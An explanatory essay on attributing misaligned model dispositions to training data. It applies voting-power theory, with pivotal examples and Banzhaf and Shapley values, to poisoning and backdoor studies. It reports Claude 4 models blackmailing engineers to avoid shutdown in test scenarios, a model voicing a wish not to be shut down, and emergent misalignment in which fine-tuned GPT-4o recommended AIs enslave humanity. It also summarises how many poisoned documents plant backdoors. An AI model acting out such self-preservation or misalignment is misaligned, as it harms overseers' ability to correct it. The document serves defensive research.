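# Attributing misaligned model behaviour to training data when examples act in groups

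## Tracing a model's disposition to its training data

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a trained model's behaviour. It grew out of statistics, where researchers wanted to know which data points were pulling a fitted line away from the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) survey the methods in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* and describe the aim as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training examples.

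Most work on training data attribution relates one training example to one output, such as a photograph that led a model to call a husky a wolf. A disposition is a tendency a model shows across many prompts, such as flattering users, so there is no single output to explain. Usually, no single training example explains it either. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples generally act as a group, even when they influence a single prediction.

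### What counts as a training example

Developers train a large language model in stages, and "example" means something different at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an example is a document or part of one. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners published the data for every stage of their Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the pretraining text contains up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic papers and code. Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one such model an unfinished sentence about who was the US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

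Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but uses a much smaller set of exchanges in question-and-answer form. Each example is a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. Preference training comes next, and its examples are comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Developers can train the model on these comparisons directly, or train a second model to predict the labels and use its predictions as a reward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150 thousand comparisons for preference training.

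Reinforcement learning, the method that uses such rewards, complicates attribution because the model produces its own training examples during training. It generates responses (rollouts), a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Removing one early rollout may therefore change all the later ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studies attribution in this setting. Nautiyal observes that researchers have mostly validated attribution methods in supervised settings. Much of the evidence about misaligned behaviour also comes from fine-tuning on sets of a few thousand fixed examples.

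### Four dispositions and how to score them

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's mistaken beliefs instead of giving accurate information. Deception is the tendency to give people a false or misleading account, for instance of what the model has just done, when it has the accurate one. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary testing can miss it because the testers do not know the trigger.

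Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and in some of them it recommended that AIs enslave humanity. The original model gave misaligned answers to the same questions 0% of the time.

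In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give each model 44 prompts, collect ten completions per prompt, and have another language model grade each completion from 0 to 9 for alignment. The share of the 440 completions graded below 3, the threshold for misalignment, is one behaviour score. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses scores for two traits, sycophancy and "evil". For any such score, v(S) denotes how strongly a model trained on the set of examples S shows the behaviour in question.

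### The counterfactual question

Attribution then means predicting how v(S) would change if S were different. In the framing of *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), someone chooses the training data, a learning algorithm turns the data into a model, and a measurement turns the model into a number. An attribution method predicts that number from the data without running the algorithm. The effect of a group of examples T, for instance, is the difference between v(S) and the score of a model trained on S without T.

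A training document's resemblance to a model's answer is a poor measure of its influence on that answer. A document can look very much like a flattering answer and have had no effect on it, and a document that looks quite different can have influenced it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports estimates of which training passages most influenced a reply in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. In a small model, the most influential passages shared strings of words with the reply and little else. In a model of 52 billion parameters, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

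Retraining without a group of examples and measuring the behaviour again gives an exact answer about that group, but nobody can do this for every possible group. A set of n examples has 2<sup>n</sup> subsets, so twenty examples already give more than a million possible training sets, and the 6,000 coding tasks of Betley and colleagues give a number with 1,807 digits. Ettinger and colleagues report that one pass through the whole training process for their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is far cheaper, but there are still too many subsets to retrain on each one. Practical methods therefore estimate a group's effect. Some retrain on a sample of subsets, and others use gradients, which give the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters.

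### Why developers want to know

The simplest reason to trace a disposition to its training data is to remove the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward used to train that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. By then the habit had spread to answers without the personality, and many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data. The cause was a reward acting on many responses, not any individual response, and the company suspects that some of those responses were then reused as training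 data.

Attribution also matters for auditing, when a developer has several competing explanations for a worrying behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, whether it was a side effect of other training, or whether a gap in the safety training had left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They trained models on different data and concluded that the gap was the main cause. The vast majority of the safety data was ordinary chat, and none of it showed a model using tools. Such a gap is hard to find by ranking the examples in the training set, because the examples that mattered were missing from it. Asking how v(S) would change if examples were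 added covers this case.

Another reason to trace a model's behaviour to its training data is to find out who is responsible for it. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors and take pretraining data from a public web that anyone can write to. If a model turns out to have a backdoor, people will want to know whose documents put it there. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tests attribution methods on more routine uses (choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased material, and finding the source of factual statements) and reports that no method was best at all of them.

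### A vote as a model of training

Voting theory has long studied how much one member of a group matters, given what the others do. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) sets out the standard framework, the simple voting game. The game has a finite set of voters, and any subset S of them is a coalition, which can be read as the people who vote yes. The assembly's rule is a function v, with v(S) = 1 if the yes votes of S are enough to pass the motion and v(S) = 0 if they are not. Coalitions with v(S) = 1 are winning and the rest are losing. The definition also requires that the empty coalition loses, that the coalition of all voters wins, and that a winning coalition still wins if it gains members, which is called monotonicity.

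Many voting rules can be described by giving each voter a weight and passing a motion when the weights of the yes voters add up to at least a quota. These weights can be misleading about a voter's influence. Napel opens with the example of a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a motion and none can do so alone, so the member with 15% has the same opportunities as the member with 48%.

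In training, the examples can be treated as the voters. An example votes yes if it is in the training set and no if it is left out. The training set is the coalition, and the motion passes if the trained model shows the behaviour. Part of this approach is established practice. Hammoudeh and Lowd list the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, among the main attribution methods, and Napel points out that simple voting games are a special class of cooperative games. The motion and quota are an analogy, used here because it makes group effects easy to see.

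Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in pretraining data that paired a trigger with gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the data, as it would if the behaviour required a fixed quota of examples. The runs included no number between 100 and 250, however, so they cannot show how sharp the threshold is.

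The voting analogy is loose in other respects. Behaviour comes in degrees, whereas a motion can only pass or fail. A threshold can turn behaviour into a yes or no, but it hides differences in degree. Nautiyal counts a planted behaviour as present when it appears on more than 10% of test prompts, which treats a model at 15% the same as one at 100%. Unequal examples are less of a problem. *Concept Influence* finds that some misaligned examples produce higher trait scores than others, and a voting rule can represent this with unequal weights.

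Training is also random. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run, and the results can vary a good deal with them. Nautiyal trained a model three times, changing only the random seed, and the planted behaviour appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish two ways of handling this. One can average over many runs, so that v(S) describes what a training procedure tends to produce, or fix every random choice, so that v(S) describes one particular model. The two can give different answers, and someone who wants to know why the model already in use flatters its users is asking about that particular model. Most attribution work settles for the average, and v(S) has that meaning unless a single model is in question. Estimating the average still requires repeated training, and Paulo and colleagues train twelve models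 for each filtered dataset they test.

Simple voting games fit training data worst in assuming monotonicity, which means that adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Training examples can push against a behaviour, and Hammoudeh and Lowd call these opponents, as opposed to proponents. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of conversations in which the assistant gives careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, and the rate of misaligned actions in their tests fell from 22% to nearly zero. Clean text can have a milder effect of the same kind. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly wore it away. Because added examples can make a winning coalition lose, the yes-or-no framework suits a group of examples that all push the same way, and mixtures need a more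 general v.

### Five harmful examples

In a simplified case, suppose a fine-tuning set contains five harmful examples, A, B, C, D and E, each a reply that praises a user's plainly bad plan. The rest of the data stays fixed. The model becomes sycophantic if and only if at least three of the five are included in training. So v(S) = 1 when the subset S contains three or more of these examples, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to the voting rule of a five-member committee with one vote each and a quota of three.

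The outcome does not depend on chance, the five examples are interchangeable, and none of them counteracts the behaviour. There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible training sets, few enough to list. The model to be explained was trained on all five examples.

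## Pivotal examples and thresholds

If the developer had left example A out of the fine-tuning set, four flattering replies would have remained. Three are enough to make the model sycophantic, so A made no difference given the other examples in the set. Voting theorists call a voter pivotal, or critical, if their vote makes a difference given how the others vote.

Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, defines this exactly. A voter is critical with respect to a coalition S if S wins with that voter in it and loses without. The voter may already belong to S, and could then defeat the motion by leaving, or may stand outside S, and could then pass the motion by joining. Beisbart writes only about voters, but the definition carries over to training examples if "winning" means that the trained model shows the behaviour. Example i is pivotal in the training set S when

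v(S ∪ {i}) = 1 and v(S \ {i}) = 0,

where S ∪ {i} is S with i included and S \ {i} is S with i left out.

The leave-one-out effect makes the same comparison when S is the full training set N. It is the difference v(N) − v(N \ {i}), which a developer can measure by removing i and retraining. If v takes only the values 0 and 1, the effect is 1 when i is pivotal in N, −1 when i was suppressing the behaviour, and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out retraining therefore shows whether an example decides the outcome, but only for the training set the developer used.

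The 32 possible training sets in the five-example game come in six sizes:

| Examples included | Number of such training sets | Sycophantic model? | Pivotal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | none |
| 1 | 5 | no | none |
| 2 | 10 | no | the three left out |
| 3 | 10 | yes | the three included |
| 4 | 5 | yes | none |
| 5 | 1 | yes | none |

This model belongs to the last row, where no example is pivotal, so all five leave-one-out effects are 0. Removing any two examples also changes nothing, but removing any three ends the behaviour.

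If a developer removed one example at a time, retrained the model, and put the example back before removing the next, all five retrained models would be sycophantic. The developer might well decide that the flattering replies were harmless. If the developer left each example out instead, the behaviour would end at the third removal, and the developer would blame whichever example was removed third.

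The leave-one-out effects are 0 because the set contains more examples than are needed to produce the behaviour. If it had contained only A, B and C, each would have had an effect of 1. Adding D and E lowers all three effects to 0, even though A, B and C are unchanged and the model now learns from more flattery.

If the model instead becomes sycophantic only when all five examples are in the training set, removing any one of them ends the behaviour, so each leave-one-out effect rises from 0 to the maximum of 1. Only the quota has changed, from three to five. The full training set still produces the same behaviour, and the examples are still interchangeable.

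Suppose a model learns to flatter its users if its training data includes enough of five particular examples. If the threshold is four or fewer, removing any one example doesn't change the behaviour, so all five have a leave-one-out effect of 0. The effects would also be 0 if the model would have flattered its users without any of the five, perhaps because of its pretraining. A leave-one-out effect of 0 therefore cannot distinguish an irrelevant example from one in a group that is larger than the threshold. Retraining without all five would show whether they matter as a group, and finding the threshold would require retraining with two, three or four of them removed.

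### Wilmers' example

An example that is not pivotal in the full set may be pivotal in a smaller one, as the middle rows of the table show. Voting theorists use this when they measure a voter's power as the probability of being pivotal, given some assumption about how likely each coalition is. But this probability can be zero for every voter, as Beisbart shows with an example from G. Wilmers.

A committee of five decides by simple majority. There are never exactly two or three yes votes, and the other twelve ways of voting are equally likely. The committee passes a motion half the time, always with four or five votes in favour, and rejects one half the time, always with at most one vote in favour. A voter is pivotal only when the other four split evenly, which never happens, so each voter has zero power by this measure.

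The voting theorist Moshé Machover, whom Beisbart quotes, thinks it "would be absurd to claim that every voter here is powerless". Somebody's votes are deciding these motions. Machover suggests that this notion of power is too individualistic, and Beisbart agrees. Beisbart adds that measuring power only by the probability of being pivotal can also fail to distinguish between voting rules. For instance, if every vote is unanimous, nobody is pivotal under a quota of two, three or four. He proposes keeping this probability and supplementing it with the probability that a voter can change the outcome jointly with one other voter, with two others, and so on.

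Wilmers' probabilities are fairly natural for training data, even if they seem contrived for voting, where every voter would be pivotal some of the time if all 32 ways of voting were equally likely. Suppose all five flattering replies come from one contractor. The developer either buys the contractor's data or does not, and a filter that catches one of the replies will probably catch most of the others. Training sets with exactly two or three of the replies would then hardly ever arise, and in the training sets that developers actually build, no single reply would change whether a model flatters people. The replies would still be the reason that some of the resulting models do.

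### Evidence for a threshold in the number of examples

The most extensive evidence on whether real training has anything like a quota comes from Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor appeared with 250 planted documents but not with 100. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, using three random seeds for each number.

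The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and a far smaller share for the largest.

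Souly and colleagues then checked whether other properties of the data could explain the result. They resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% between runs. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Density had a smaller effect. A model updates its parameters once per batch of examples, and it needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, the "votes" are not quite equal, because two examples in the same batch count for less than two in different batches.

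Fine-tuning gave similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor reached a success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered a good deal more. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of sixteen, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, so the threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the behaviour.

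The language-switching backdoor initially worked almost perfectly however the poisoned examples were distributed, but their distribution affected how quickly later clean training weakened it. When all the poisoned examples came first in Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. So clean data can undo the effect of poisoned examples if it comes afterwards or teaches the opposite behaviour, but the amount mixed in with them hardly matters.

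Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the realistic later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) have since found that a planted behaviour can survive these stages, and survives more strongly in larger models.

These results fit a threshold in the number of examples much better than a threshold in their percentage. They do not show that the threshold is sharp, because a gradual rise between 100 and 250 documents would have given the same results as a sudden jump. The runs with 500 documents passed through every smaller number during training, but the models were only partly trained at those points.

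In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning runs and found no working backdoor below 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. Working backdoors became frequent from about 1,000 examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor became reliable at 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Over a range below those numbers, the results varied widely from run to run. Studies keep finding some kind of threshold, but it varies from about 15 examples to about 1,000, and it seems to be a range rather than a single number.

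If 250 documents are enough, a model trained on 500 such documents should behave the same when retrained with any one of them removed, so each document's leave-one-out effect would be close to zero, as in the five-example game. This is an inference from the group sizes, because Souly and colleagues did not retrain without single documents.

### Can attribution methods find planted examples?

Poisoning experiments give attribution researchers a list of the examples that caused the behaviour, which they usually lack. A researcher can fine-tune a model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, score them all with an attribution method, and check whether the poisoned ones get the highest scores.

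In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, and the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. A method scores 1 if it ranks every poisoned example above every clean one, and random ranking scores about 0.05, the share of examples that were poisoned.

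One method, the influence function, uses gradients to estimate how a small change in one example's training weight would change the behaviour. It scored 0.060, 0.054 and 0.042 on the three models, which is no better than chance. The other existing gradient methods scored between 0.038 and 0.113. The team's own method, RepT, scored 1.000 on all three models. It compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which that state would have to change to begin the response.

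The gradient methods did better when the poisoned examples were openly harmful, with the best of them, LESS, scoring between 0.59 and 0.73. Li and colleagues say the methods did worse in the backdoor test because its clean and poisoned examples closely resemble each other.

The threshold also suggests caution in reading these scores. With 250 poisoned examples and a backdoor that almost always works, the true leave-one-out effect of each poisoned example may be close to zero, as it is for a clean example. A method that estimated those effects perfectly could therefore fail the test. RepT passes by identifying which examples belong together, and its scores measure resemblance. They are useful for finding a group to remove, but they don't show how much each member contributed.

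A year later, much the same team compared the effect of removing an example with the effect of changing its weight (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*). They calculated both effects exactly in a simple image classifier and ranked the examples by each. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.98 for the smallest change in weight and 0.77 for the largest. In a small neural network, where they re-optimised the model locally instead of retraining it from scratch, agreement was about zero. An influence function could therefore be accurate about small changes in weight and still be a poor guide to the effect of removing an example.

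They also ran a harder backdoor test on Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. Of 5,000 school science questions, 500 taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Another 500 contained the trigger in a different context and kept the right answer. Each attribution method needs a number to represent the behaviour, and the choice of number mattered a great deal. The usual choice is the loss on the whole response, which measures how badly the model predicts it. The alternative in the table is the model's raw score for the answer alone. Random ranking scored 0.105.

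| Method | Using loss on the whole response | Using the score for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 |

All four methods compare gradients, and TracIn adds up the comparisons from several points during training. It also did well with the score for the answer on Google's Gemma-2-9B (0.855), but less well on Llama-3.1-8B (0.464), which had learned the backdoor only weakly.

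Li and colleagues then removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing TracIn's selection cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% reached by removing all 500 poisoned examples. Removing the examples selected by GradSim, TRAK or LESS left the rate almost unchanged.

These results also bear on the threshold, although Li and colleagues do not discuss them that way. TracIn's selection of 500 examples contained about 420 of the poisoned ones, so about 80 stayed in the training set, and they had almost no effect. The other three methods each caught at most about 120, which left at least 380, and the attack still worked. This is consistent with a threshold somewhere between 80 and 380 poisoned examples. The estimate is rough because it rests on averages over three seeds and because the 500 questions with the trigger and the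 right answer counteracted the poisoned examples.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that handle both images and text. Removing a selected group of examples disrupted the attack, but removing the same number at random did not suppress it as much. The features used to select the group did not have to reproduce the ranking of examples by individual influence.

Gradients can also link harmful behaviour to training data when there is no trigger. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They tested whether the gradients of the models' harmful answers were more similar to those of 6,000 insecure coding examples than to those of 6,000 matched secure examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen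 model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. Because the models were not fine-tuned on the secure examples, the test shows that gradients can separate data that produced the misalignment from similar data that did not. It does not show which insecure examples mattered most.

### The objection that behaviour is graded

A critic could say that the zeros in the five-example game come from treating behaviour as either present or absent. Real models flatter their users at different rates. If each flattering reply in the training data raises the rate a little, its leave-one-out effect is small but not zero, and a careful enough method could measure it and rank the examples.

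There is good evidence that some effects of training data are graded. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes research in which behaviour shifted steadily with the logarithm of the amount of poisoned preference data, and as little as 0.01% produced a measurable shift. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on data with varying shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ followed a smooth curve, approximately Δ = Cε<sup>a</sup>, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants for a given model and amount of training. This formula has no threshold, but it describes a model's general quality, and a particular disposition need not follow the same pattern.

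The backdoor results of Souly and colleagues are graded as well when one looks closely enough. For the fine-tuned Llama model they fitted a formula for the success rate, given k poisoned examples in a training set of n:

success rate = 0.86 × n<sup>−r</sup>, where r = 0.86<sup>k</sup>.

As k grows, r shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 86%. The curve is smooth, so removing one poisoned example always lowers the success rate, by an amount that depends on where the model sits on the curve. With n = 10,000, going from 15 poisoned examples to 14 lowers the success rate by 4.8 percentage points, from 33.0% to 28.2%. Going from 50 to 49 lowers it by about 0.07 points, and going from 100 to 99 by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop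 will shrink in the same way on any curve that levels off.

The effects are therefore not exactly zero, as the critic says, but most of the conclusions from the voting game still hold for a graded curve. An example has a noticeable effect on the steep part of the curve, where the number of examples is close to what the behaviour requires, and almost no effect on the plateau. Developers are most likely to investigate a behaviour when it is strong, and by then the model is often already on the plateau.

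Effects this small are also very hard to observe, because two training runs on identical data can give different results. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the random seed, with a number of poisoned examples close to the threshold, and the success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Suppose the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of s points, and removing one example lowers its average by d points. For that drop to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs about 8(s/d)<sup>2</sup> runs with the example and as many without it. If s is 10 points, a drop of 4.8 points takes about 35 runs on each side, and a drop of 0.07 points takes more than 160,000. Runs probably vary less on the plateau, but even if s were 1 point, testing a single example for the smaller drop would take more than 1,600 runs on each side.

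Researchers can measure small effects, but only for one particular model. Gradient methods calculate these effects without any retraining, and fixing every random choice, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, removes the variation between runs. A developer who cleans the data and trains again will usually use a new seed, and an effect of 0.07 points in the old run is a poor predictor of what removing the example will do in the new one.

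## Averaging an example's effect over many training sets

Whether a training example is pivotal depends on what else is in the training set, just as whether a voter is pivotal depends on how everyone else votes. Voting theorists handle this by averaging over every way the other voters might vote to calculate how often that voter would decide the outcome.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first measure of this kind in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He assumed that the other voters say yes or no at random, and he defined a voter's power as the amount by which that voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He pointed out that this amount is half the probability that the voter is decisive. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how almost everyone then forgot his work. Lloyd Shapley and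 Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954, based on Shapley's rule for dividing the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In 1965 John Banzhaf, a lawyer interested in whether weighted voting could satisfy the US Supreme Court's rulings on equal representation, reinvented much of Penrose's approach. James Coleman reinvented it again in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work.

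### The Banzhaf and Shapley values

An example's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the behaviour score when example i joins S. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of this quantity over all coalitions of the other examples. With n examples in total there are 2<sup>n−1</sup> such coalitions, so

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2<sup>n−1</sup>) × Σ<sub>S</sub> [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

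The Shapley value is an average over orders. Suppose someone adds the examples to an empty training set one at a time, in random order, and retrains the model after each addition. The Shapley value of i is the average change in the score at the moment when i joins. Since i is equally likely to come at any point in the order, this is the same as averaging within each coalition size and then across the sizes:

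Shapley value of i = (1 / n) × (m<sub>0</sub> + m<sub>1</sub> + … + m<sub>n−1</sub>),

where m<sub>k</sub> is the average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of k other examples.

In the five-example game, where any three flattering replies make the model sycophantic, A changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four are present. This is true of 6 of the 16 possible coalitions of those four, so A's Banzhaf value is 6/16, or 0.375. In a random order, A changes the outcome only if it comes third, which happens one time in five, so its Shapley value is 0.2. Both values are positive, although A's leave-one-out effect is 0.

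The Shapley and Banzhaf values both belong to a family called semivalues. As Wang and Jia (2022) explain in *Data Banzhaf*, every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each coalition the same weight and so favours sizes near the middle, which have more coalitions. The leave-one-out effect is also a semivalue, with all its weight on the coalition of all the other examples. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) covers a wider class, in which the weights can also differ from one example to another.

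The next table gives the value of each example in the five-example game, and in versions of the game with other thresholds.

| Examples needed for sycophancy | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each example's Shapley value is 0.2 whatever the threshold, because the five examples are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover criticise Shapley and Shubik's index because it is 1/n under both unanimity and majority rule, although a committee member seems to have a different amount of power in each case. The Banzhaf value does vary with the threshold, but it is 0.0625 both when the threshold is one and when it is five, even though removing one example from the full set changes nothing in the first case and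 ends the behaviour in the second.

### Which training sets to average over

The Banzhaf value equals the probability that A is pivotal if each of the other examples has an even chance of being in the training set. Developers rarely build training sets like that. A filter might remove about 10% of the data, for instance, so that each example stays with probability 0.9. If each of the other four is present with probability p, independently of the rest, A is pivotal with probability

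6p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>.

A's average effect is 0.375 at p = 0.5, about 0.049 at p = 0.9, and about 0.0006 at p = 0.99. As p approaches 1, nearly all the weight falls on the full training set, so the average approaches the leave-one-out effect, which is 0. Two analysts who agree about the outcome of all 32 possible training runs could therefore report values for A that differ by a factor of about 600, just because they chose different values of p.

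Averaging 6p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is exactly 0.2. Philip Straffin derived Shapley and Shubik's index in a similar way in 1977, by assuming that all voters share one unknown probability of voting yes. Felsenthal and Machover object that such voters act like clones, which is a substantial assumption about people. This assumption is less strange for training examples from one source, because a stricter filter or a smaller purchase would make all of them less likely to be included.

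The right p depends on the decision being made. A developer who plans to filter lightly and retrain should use a p near 1, which keeps the sampled training sets close to the current one. A developer choosing between very different data mixtures has reason to use a lower p, or to average over several values of p.

The choice matters more as the number of examples grows. For n voters under simple majority rule, with p = 0.5, Penrose's approximation to the probability of being pivotal is

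√(2 / πn).

This approximation gives 0.357 for five voters, close to the exact 0.375, and 0.079 for 101 voters. Multiplying the number of voters by a hundred cuts each voter's Banzhaf value to about a tenth of its original size, and their Shapley value, 1/n, to a hundredth.

Suppose a backdoor required exactly 250 planted documents and the training data contained 500. By these formulas, each document would have a Banzhaf value of about 0.036, a Shapley value of 0.002 and a leave-one-out effect of 0. If the backdoor required only 200 documents, the Banzhaf value would drop to about one in a million, because a random half of the 500 would nearly always be enough. If it required 250 but each document were present with probability 0.9, a document's chance of being pivotal would be less than one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Real thresholds are more gradual, which would make these contrasts less extreme.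 Still, a Banzhaf value near zero is no better evidence that an example is irrelevant than a leave-one-out effect of zero, because averaging helps only if enough of the weight falls on training sets near the threshold.

Where there is no threshold, the Shapley value has a different bias. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, treat whole datasets as the players and assume that the score depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data. A dataset added to k similar ones makes up roughly 1/k of the pool, so it changes the score by an amount proportional to 1/k. With I datasets in total, averaging over all pool sizes gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … divided by I, which is approximately (log I)/I. With 1,000 datasets, about half of that sum comes from pools of 23 or fewer, so a dataset's Shapley value depends heavily on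 its effect when the model is trained on very little other data. The Banzhaf value instead puts nearly all its weight on pools of around 500.

This result probably applies better to general accuracy than to backdoors. In the model that Tamine and colleagues use, the score depends only on the proportions of the data, so doubling every dataset would not change it. But whether the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

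### Influence or a share of a prize

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two ideas of power. They regard the Banzhaf value as a measure of influence, meaning a voter's ability to affect whether a motion passes, and the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. They follow Coleman, who pointed out in 1971 that most collective decisions involve no prize to divide; a new law, for example, affects everyone, including those who voted against it.

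They write only about voting, but the distinction is useful for attribution. A developer who wants to get rid of a model's tendency to flatter its users needs to know how v(S) would change if S were different, which is a question about influence. The tendency is not a quantity that the training examples split between them. An expected share is the right thing to calculate when there is something to share. For example, if a company sets aside a fixed sum to pay the people whose data it used, their payments have to add up to that sum.

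The requirement that the values add up to the total is also what sets the Shapley value apart mathematically. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- An example that never changes the score has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference have the same value.
- If one score is a weighted sum of two others, so are the values.
- The values of all the examples add up to v(N), the score of the full training set, when the score without any examples is zero.

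The last of these is called efficiency, and a semivalue need not satisfy it. Wang and Jia report the argument that machine learning can drop this requirement because scores such as accuracy are not money and many applications use only the ranking of the examples.

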